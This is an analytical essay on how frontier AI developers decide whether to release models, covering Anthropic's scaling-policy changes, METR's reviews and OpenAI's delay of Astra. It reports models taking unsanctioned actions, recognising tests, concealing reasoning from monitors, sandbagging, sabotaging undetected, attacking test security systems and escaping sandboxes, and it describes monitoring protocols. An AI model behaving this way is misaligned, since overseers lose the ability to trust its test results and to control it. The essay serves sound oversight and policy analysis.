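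In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now commonly allowed days for safety testing where it had once allowed months, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests and fewer resources as well as less time. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI continued to release models that spring.

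Because it comes from eight sources, this is stronger evidence of a general change in practice than the GPT-4o story. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence, because a new generation of model takes longer to test than an improved version of one the company already understands, and automated tests can run in hours once they are built. A few days may be enough if nothing surprising turns up.

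In February 2025, a controlled trial at Anthropic produced a surprising result, indicating that a forthcoming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the company's frontier red team, which studies Claude's most dangerous abilities, learned of the result at a conference in Santa Clara. According to TIME, they went through the data in a hotel room for hours but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days, until they were certain. Logan Graham, who leads the team, recalled the episode for the magazine, so this is a company's account of its own good behaviour, though a ten-day delay was a real disadvantage for a business in close competition.

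If OpenAI's testers had got a result like that on the sixth day of their week with GPT-4o, they would have had one day to explain it. A short schedule is most dangerous in this situation, because the people who want to launch on time have the strongest reason to accept an innocent explanation.

Less time also means fewer test runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, a tester with time for only five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing none (0.79^5 ≈ 0.31). Even 43 clean runs would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about 7%, a limit still far too high for a dangerous action by a model that customers will use millions of times.

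### Who has to prove what

More testing time reduces the number of unclear results but doesn't eliminate them, so a developer needs a rule for handling them. It can release a model unless the tests show danger, or hold the model back unless the tests rule danger out. Suppose a company tests 100 models over several years, and 5 of them would in fact give novices meaningful help with a weapon.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Release unless danger is shown | Hold unless danger is ruled out |
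|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger shown | 2 | 0 | Hold | Hold |
| Unclear | 3 | 30 | Release | Hold |
| Danger ruled out | 0 | 65 | Release | Release |

Under the permissive rule, the company releases 98 models, including 3 dangerous ones. Under the strict rule, it releases 65 models, all harmless, and holds back 30 harmless ones. The strict rule is better if one dangerous release does more harm than ten needless delays. That is easy to believe if the danger is a pandemic, but less obvious if it is hacking, where a delay also hinders defenders.

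People who favour the permissive rule point out that no test can prove a model harmless in every situation, so a company that applied the strict rule literally would never release anything. This is a good reason to require strong evidence instead of certainty. But the permissive rule rewards careless testing, which is a worse problem. A company that barely looks for danger will seldom find any, and can release almost everything. Under the strict rule, a company that wants to release a model has a reason to pay for tests good enough to clear it. It also has a reason to choose tests that are easy to pass, so the strict rule works best when somebody else chooses them.

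Anthropic followed the strict rule with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and needed only ten days to satisfy itself. Three months later it could not do the same for Claude Opus 4. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the new model had been better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons in internal tests. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that such models might be capable of helping would-be terrorists make a biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold at which its policy required stronger safeguards, but the model's knowledge had improved so much that the company could no longer clearly rule this out. It released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg).

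This decision treated the model as dangerous when choosing safeguards and as acceptable when deciding whether to sell it. In the example, the company would release all 33 models with unclear test results, using the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. If those safeguards prevented 90% of the harm, the 3 dangerous models would together do 30% as much damage as one released without safeguards, and customers would still get the 30 harmless models. Some legitimate users would be hindered, because a filter that blocks weapons research can also block ordinary biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the abilities the company wants to keep from malicious users are the same ones that make AI promising for scientists.

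The compromise is sensible if the safeguards work, but a company can be wrong about that too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Some evidence also favours the safeguards, although a company can count only the attempts at misuse that it detects. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the company had seen worrying results in trials of biological assistance and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

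Releasing a model behind safeguards when its test results are unclear makes most sense if the danger comes from users. A filter can block a user's request, but it offers less protection against a model that acts to evade its controls. Release also makes more sense when the company keeps the weights and can still repair a faulty filter. In August 2026, OpenAI instead delayed Astra, a model that might have been at the Critical level, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

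As models improve, more of them fall into the unclear row. If every result were unclear, a company would release every model under the permissive rule and none under the strict one. The decision would then depend only on which rule the company had chosen.

### Why newer results are harder to read

The example assumed that a dangerous model never passes its tests. But if a dangerous model can detect a test and behave well only while it lasts, it could pass, and developers following either rule would then release it.

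AISI and Anthropic both investigated Mythos 5's behaviour further and found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this is because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested. The answer matters for release because the newest models are safer if training has improved, but may be no safer than Mythos 5 if they have only become better at spotting tests. In that case, the good results would make people less careful with them.

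METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised the same problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. In its August risk report, Anthropic said one limitation of its argument was that such awareness might be more common than it believed.

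Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is sound if a flawed model could recognise the test and pass it too. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, which is odds of 1 to 4. The model then passes two independent sets of tests, and a sound model is five times as likely as a flawed one to pass each set. The odds of a flaw fall to 1 to 20 after the first set and 1 to 100 after the second, or a chance of about 1%. But if a flawed model would recognise the second set and pass it as easily as a sound one, that set provides no information and the chance stays at about 5%. If it would do the same with both sets, the chance stays at 20%.

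Anthropic combines evidence in a similar way to argue that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It draws on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and a direct assessment of their alignment. From two of these four, it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring findings can support a strong conclusion if no single mistake could have produced them all. However, if a model can recognise tests, more than one of these findings could be misleading.

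Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it is about to deceive someone, a tester can see the intention as well as the act. But this depends on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the model's behaviour. When training rewards or penalises the reasoning, a model can learn to leave out whatever gets a low grade and carry on acting as before. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August report, Mowshowitz highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to such pressure, in his words "quite a lot". Innocent reasoning from these models is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though suspicious reasoning is still a warning.

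It has become difficult to test how well models can automate AI research. By 2026, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic's conclusion about its models' abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff. METR did not think that the company had adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

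Asking staff has some merit, because people who use a model every day for research know better than most outsiders which parts of the job it can do. But one changed answer in a survey of 16 moves the result by about six percentage points, and the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic's researchers had already found this threshold uncomfortably subjective in February. The company changed the threshold's definition before the August report, so any comparison of the two reports has to account for that change as well as for the different models.

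METR examined the August version with much better access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. Here too, a company's response would depend on how much proof it required. It would carry on as before if it responded only to a demonstrated crossing, but would strengthen its safeguards at once if it treated a plausible crossing as Anthropic treated Opus 4.

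### METR's October 2026 review

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of its case on misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the report and obtained further non-public evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

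Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

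Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They relied less on the company's safeguards or on its success in giving the models good aims. A model with bad aims may still lack the skill to carry out a long, complicated plan without being caught. Anthropic's own argument starts from a similar claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

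The reviewers had much less confidence in the methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same approach would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's account of the August report mentions a similar lapse, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

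A reassuring result is weak evidence that the risk is low if the method would probably give the same result when the risk was high. The agreement between METR and Anthropic therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' own judgement of what the models could do. That judgement will go out of date, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last. A developer that relies on its models' limitations has to make its case again for each new model, and at some point it will no longer be able to. It would then need the evidence about aims and safeguards that the reviewers found inadequate.

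People who would release a model unless danger is shown can fairly cite this review, since independent experts looked for a high risk and did not find one. So can people who would hold a model until danger is ruled out, because those experts said that the report did not rule out misalignment. Mowshowitz wrote in October that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. "Affirmed" slightly overstates METR's conclusion, which was a best guess based on a single document.

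*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a later arrangement that gives METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees. The October review was done without this access. Better access allows a reviewer to check a company's claims against its records, as well as whether its argument is coherent. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

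It also left outsiders with less to examine. Anthropic redacted nothing from the lightweight October review, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the November assessment, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders still have to rely largely on METR's judgement about whether those conclusions are right.

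## Promises to hold a model back, and the delay of OpenAI's Astra

When a test result is unclear, a company has to interpret it under pressure from an approaching launch date and competitors. Developers have tried to avoid this by deciding in advance which abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each would require. They promise not to release a model that reaches a threshold until those safeguards exist.

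People who disagree about the risk can accept the same promise if it takes this form, known as an if-then commitment. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help a novice make a weapon gives up nothing by agreeing to stop if one does, while someone who expects it gets the delay they want. The company also decides before it knows how much it would lose by delaying. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' safety frameworks share. But if nobody can tell whether a model has reached the threshold, or if the company can rewrite the promise once keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise only postpones the dispute.

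### Anthropic's promise and its exception

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model exceeded certain capability levels, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights, or pause development and release if it could not do so in time. According to GovAI, Anthropic presented the policy as a promise to the public not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic says it expected that one company might be unable to provide the highest levels of protection alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

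The policy also contained an exception for rivals' conduct, which was narrow at first. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Its promise to stop therefore depended on its competitors' behaviour, and when several companies are only months apart, at least one is likely to have weaker safeguards than the most careful.

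Anthropic's compliance in these years was good but imperfect. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic elicitation techniques out of others, and designed the tests in one area without the safety margin it had promised. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them. That month it also amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. A company that writes its own standard can always amend it instead of meeting it, although Anthropic published all of these changes and none was large.

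### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in a blog post quoted by GovAI that this was the biggest change.

Anthropic now keeps two lists of safeguards. It promises to carry out the first whatever its competitors do. That list consists mainly of protections Anthropic already had, such as the ASL-3 filters and security controls against chemical and biological weapons. The second list describes what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations, but it does not promise to follow them on its own.

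Anthropic also moved the duty to justify automated AI research to the list of recommendations. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would have had to make an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, though it found the judgement difficult. Two weeks later it abolished both the threshold and the duty. The new threshold, a doubling in the rate of AI progress, is close to the next-higher threshold in the old policy.

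GovAI points out that Anthropic has reversed its default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and will go further if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. Uncertainty about what rivals are doing therefore used to favour stronger safeguards but now favours weaker ones.

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish risk reports every three to six months, covering released models and some internal ones. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals against which it publicly grades itself. It calls these goals ambitious but explicitly says they are not hard commitments. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

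Anthropic made three smaller revisions over the next three months. The latest as of July was version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. This answered readers who had wondered whether Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but it did not restore the promise, because any company is free to pause.

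### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument, which builds on its case for staying at the frontier, is that if one developer stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. In its new policy, Anthropic warns that a pause by only one developer "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had hoped that governments would solve this problem, but by 2026 it saw little progress in Washington. Karnofsky wrote that sufficient regulation was not looking likely.

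Anthropic also found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold has little chance of persuading rivals and governments to act.

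Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for a single company to put in place. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky stressed how much work even the ASL-3 protections had taken. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

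The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Suppose its researchers think a model is about as likely as not to have crossed one. If crossing it means switching on filters that the company has already built, the company can easily err on the side of caution. If it means stopping work for a year, everyone with a stake in the company has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive, and honest people may do so without noticing that the stakes influenced them. The public then hears that the model is below the threshold and underestimates the risk.

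Anthropic's own decisions fit this account but do not prove it. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards when they were ready, without being certain they were required. It also found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold that would have brought more demanding requirements, though that finding may simply have been correct.

Removing the penalty makes it easier to be honest, but an honest answer then has fewer consequences. Keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide whether a model had reached the threshold would also have dealt with the incentive. Anthropic objected that there were no well-established organisations to carry out broad external review. That objection has weakened since February, because METR reviewed parts of the company's risk report in October and November.

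### Objections to dropping the pause

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund initially reacted negatively to version 3.0 but ended up somewhat in favour of it. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Publishing a risk report that describes the risk as unacceptable but justifies release anyway would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken their promises without becoming more transparent in return.

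They nevertheless preferred the new policy to the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and stopped when it had to, but it believed this would have meant falling behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little marginal risk even when they added a lot. Instead, it admitted that it did not expect to stop alone, and Williams and Freund thought this honesty was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

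Their conclusion depends on the prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If that is right, the public lost very little with version 3.0. If there was a fair chance that Anthropic would have kept its promise at a dangerous moment, the public lost much more, and even a large number of published reports might not make up for it. Anthropic also had intermediate options. Williams and Freund suggest committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the Roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. They add that a company whose main excuse is the lack of regulation ought to campaign harder for regulation.

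Anthropic lost some trust as well. Many people had thought the pause commitment was binding, and the company had not corrected them, although the exception had been in the document from the start. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and a group of prominent figures signed a public statement against the company. The statement, reproduced in the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause.

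Anthropic answers the charge of hypocrisy with the argument about collective action. It can believe that everyone should slow down and still think it would be harmful to slow down alone. That position is consistent, but a company that simply wanted to stay ahead would say the same thing. The pause commitment had been one of the few things that let outsiders tell these two motives apart.

### OpenAI's thresholds

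OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version covers three kinds of ability and defines two levels of each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human intervention |
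| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

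At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a biological or cyber model, and adequate security while it develops one. At the Critical level, a model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. If a model reaches that level before OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, the company must "halt further development" until it has. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical standard and no Critical model, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

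Like Anthropic, OpenAI allowed itself an exception based on what rivals do. It can lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. But it must say publicly that it is doing so, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are stricter than those in version 2 of Anthropic's policy, where a rival only had to approach a threshold to trigger the exception.

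One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was better organised but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release of Astra

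The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 led OpenAI to change how it trained its models before it had found any of them to be Critical. The company had been monitoring the frontier training runs and internal coding agents it considered most dangerous, but not every test in which a model could use software tools. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke out, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed to OpenAI having underestimated the model's abilities. The safeguards on OpenAI's released products were off during the test. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI later said it believed those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

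Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work separately before allowing it to resume, and required changes in some cases. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next model, Astra, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

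On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extending its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. Since OpenAI had not announced a release date, outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

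OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards before going ahead. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks had yet to move to more secure systems.

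The new monitoring system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a serious breach seems likely, staff then have 30 minutes to prove it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitors need about 20% as much computing power as the models they monitor.

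This small rule is better designed than most of the larger promises. It has a deadline, and the activity stops if people are still unsure when the deadline passes. The Preparedness Framework sets no such default for when test results leave OpenAI unsure whether a model is Critical.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after saying it was on hold. The company said the new safety and security requirements were in place, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. OpenAI also said in the post that it now considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

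The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defence, received the model before it became broadly available. OpenAI blocked Astra's most advanced hacking functions at first and planned to open them gradually, starting with a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this would also prevent some legitimate work by defenders. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' versions of Astra used tools, and warned that the monitoring would sometimes stop harmless tasks by mistake.

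OpenAI's evidence for these safeguards came largely from comparing Astra with its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and checks on users provide further protection. Another test imitated the Hugging Face incident by giving the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

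These are large improvements, but another finding makes the last result harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The model OpenAI released was harder to monitor than its predecessor, although the company had made monitoring one of its three main protections.

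The company replied that these failures occurred mostly when testers told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. That is a reasonable argument for release if Astra is as well aligned as its tests suggest. But when a model reveals less of its reasoning, it is harder to check whether the tests are right.

### Anthropic's decision not to pause

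On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards set out in a 186-page report. OpenAI published its account of the two-week pause the following Tuesday. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

The two positions could both be right, because one company has more reason to stop if its models are worse behaved or less well contained than the other's. OpenAI had found a gap in its monitoring and had a new model that might be Critical. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

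Anthropic's confidence was still open to question. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally connected them to the internet. Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, whereas METR's October review relied mainly on the models' limited abilities.

The companies' policies also covered different dangers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for hacking, and earlier versions had listed cyber operations only as something to assess. A model with Astra's abilities would therefore have reached a Critical threshold under OpenAI's policy but no comparable threshold under Anthropic's. Anthropic was still careful about hacking, though its policy did not require this. In June it had released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management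 for research, described the company's approach as "deliberately more conservative".

OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' abilities got ahead of its work on safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the decision. She argued that having enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety matters more than a fixed delay. But the company decides how much time is enough, and it is under pressure to release the model.

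### How much the written rules decided

The Preparedness Framework influenced what happened to Astra. Because OpenAI had defined Critical hacking abilities more than a year earlier, its testers knew what to look for, and the company could not easily present the result as only good news about a capable product. OpenAI told the public the day after it reached its conclusion, before it was certain. The framework also gave people at OpenAI who wanted more time a written reason to ask for it.

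But the threshold does not seem to have caused the largest reductions in training. In its September post, OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, and the framework has no rule for responding to a break-in. A company with no safety framework might have paused for the same reason.

The instruction to halt development also had less effect than its wording suggests. It applies when a model has reached the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached that level. On 1 September, it confirmed in a single post that Astra had reached it and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never had to stop all work on Astra, because it never publicly had a confirmed Critical model without safeguards it considered adequate. This resembles the incentive that Karnofsky and Anthropic described,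 since a developer can delay a burdensome declaration until it is ready for the consequences. In OpenAI's favour, it imposed strict controls while the result was still uncertain, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

OpenAI decided most of the rest as it went along. In April 2025 it had not said what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it worked out Astra's requirements after the model existed, while customers were waiting for it. It then judged for itself whether Astra met them. An if-then commitment is supposed to set the standard in advance, because people are more impartial before they know which product it will delay.

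OpenAI had expected to update its framework before reaching this point, but the framework was still out of date when Astra launched. On 18 August the company said it would revise the document to cover training as well as release. At the end of September, it wrote in its post on safety cases that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. It has, however, described its current practices. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, covers stronger isolation for training and the use of OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from hardened virtual machines. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to release. These practices may well be stricter than anything in the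 2025 framework, but describing them does not commit the company to continuing them.

There is also some doubt about who applies the rules. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

California's SB 53 could make some of these promises enforceable, but both companies keep separate documents to satisfy that law. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said the Preparedness Framework included practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company could break one of these additional promises without breaking the law.

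Anthropic's later conduct suggests that companies sometimes hold back even when no written promise makes them. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei also promised that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research to improve later models. He called for federal laws on frontier AI, as GovAI had said Anthropic's own reasoning required.

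Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose a delay that Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This counts against the view that the company would never hold back alone. It also weakens the case for removing the promise, because a company that can choose to wait six weeks could have promised a pause of limited length. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if necessary, but it has not published a test that would show when training can safely begin. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

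## Who has the authority to approve or stop a release inside a company

A promise to hold a model back means little unless someone inside the company can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic each divide that authority among several people and committees with different powers. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. An approver must agree before a release can go ahead. Someone with a veto can stop a release, but it goes ahead if they don't act in time. A right to be told about planned releases doesn't include the power to stop them, but people with a veto need that information to use it.

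### How a decision moves through OpenAI

Before OpenAI releases a model that might reach one of its capability thresholds, staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. A Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

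OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. The company's *Preparedness Framework* makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so it can decline to reappoint someone who objects too often. This arrangement reasonably aims to make one identifiable person answerable for each decision and to prevent a committee from blocking a launch by failing to meet. But the group's expertise protects the public only if the chief executive listens to its advice.

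OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that ranks above the chief executive, and its powers have grown quickly. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member and a mandate to make recommendations to the full board. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a more independent committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

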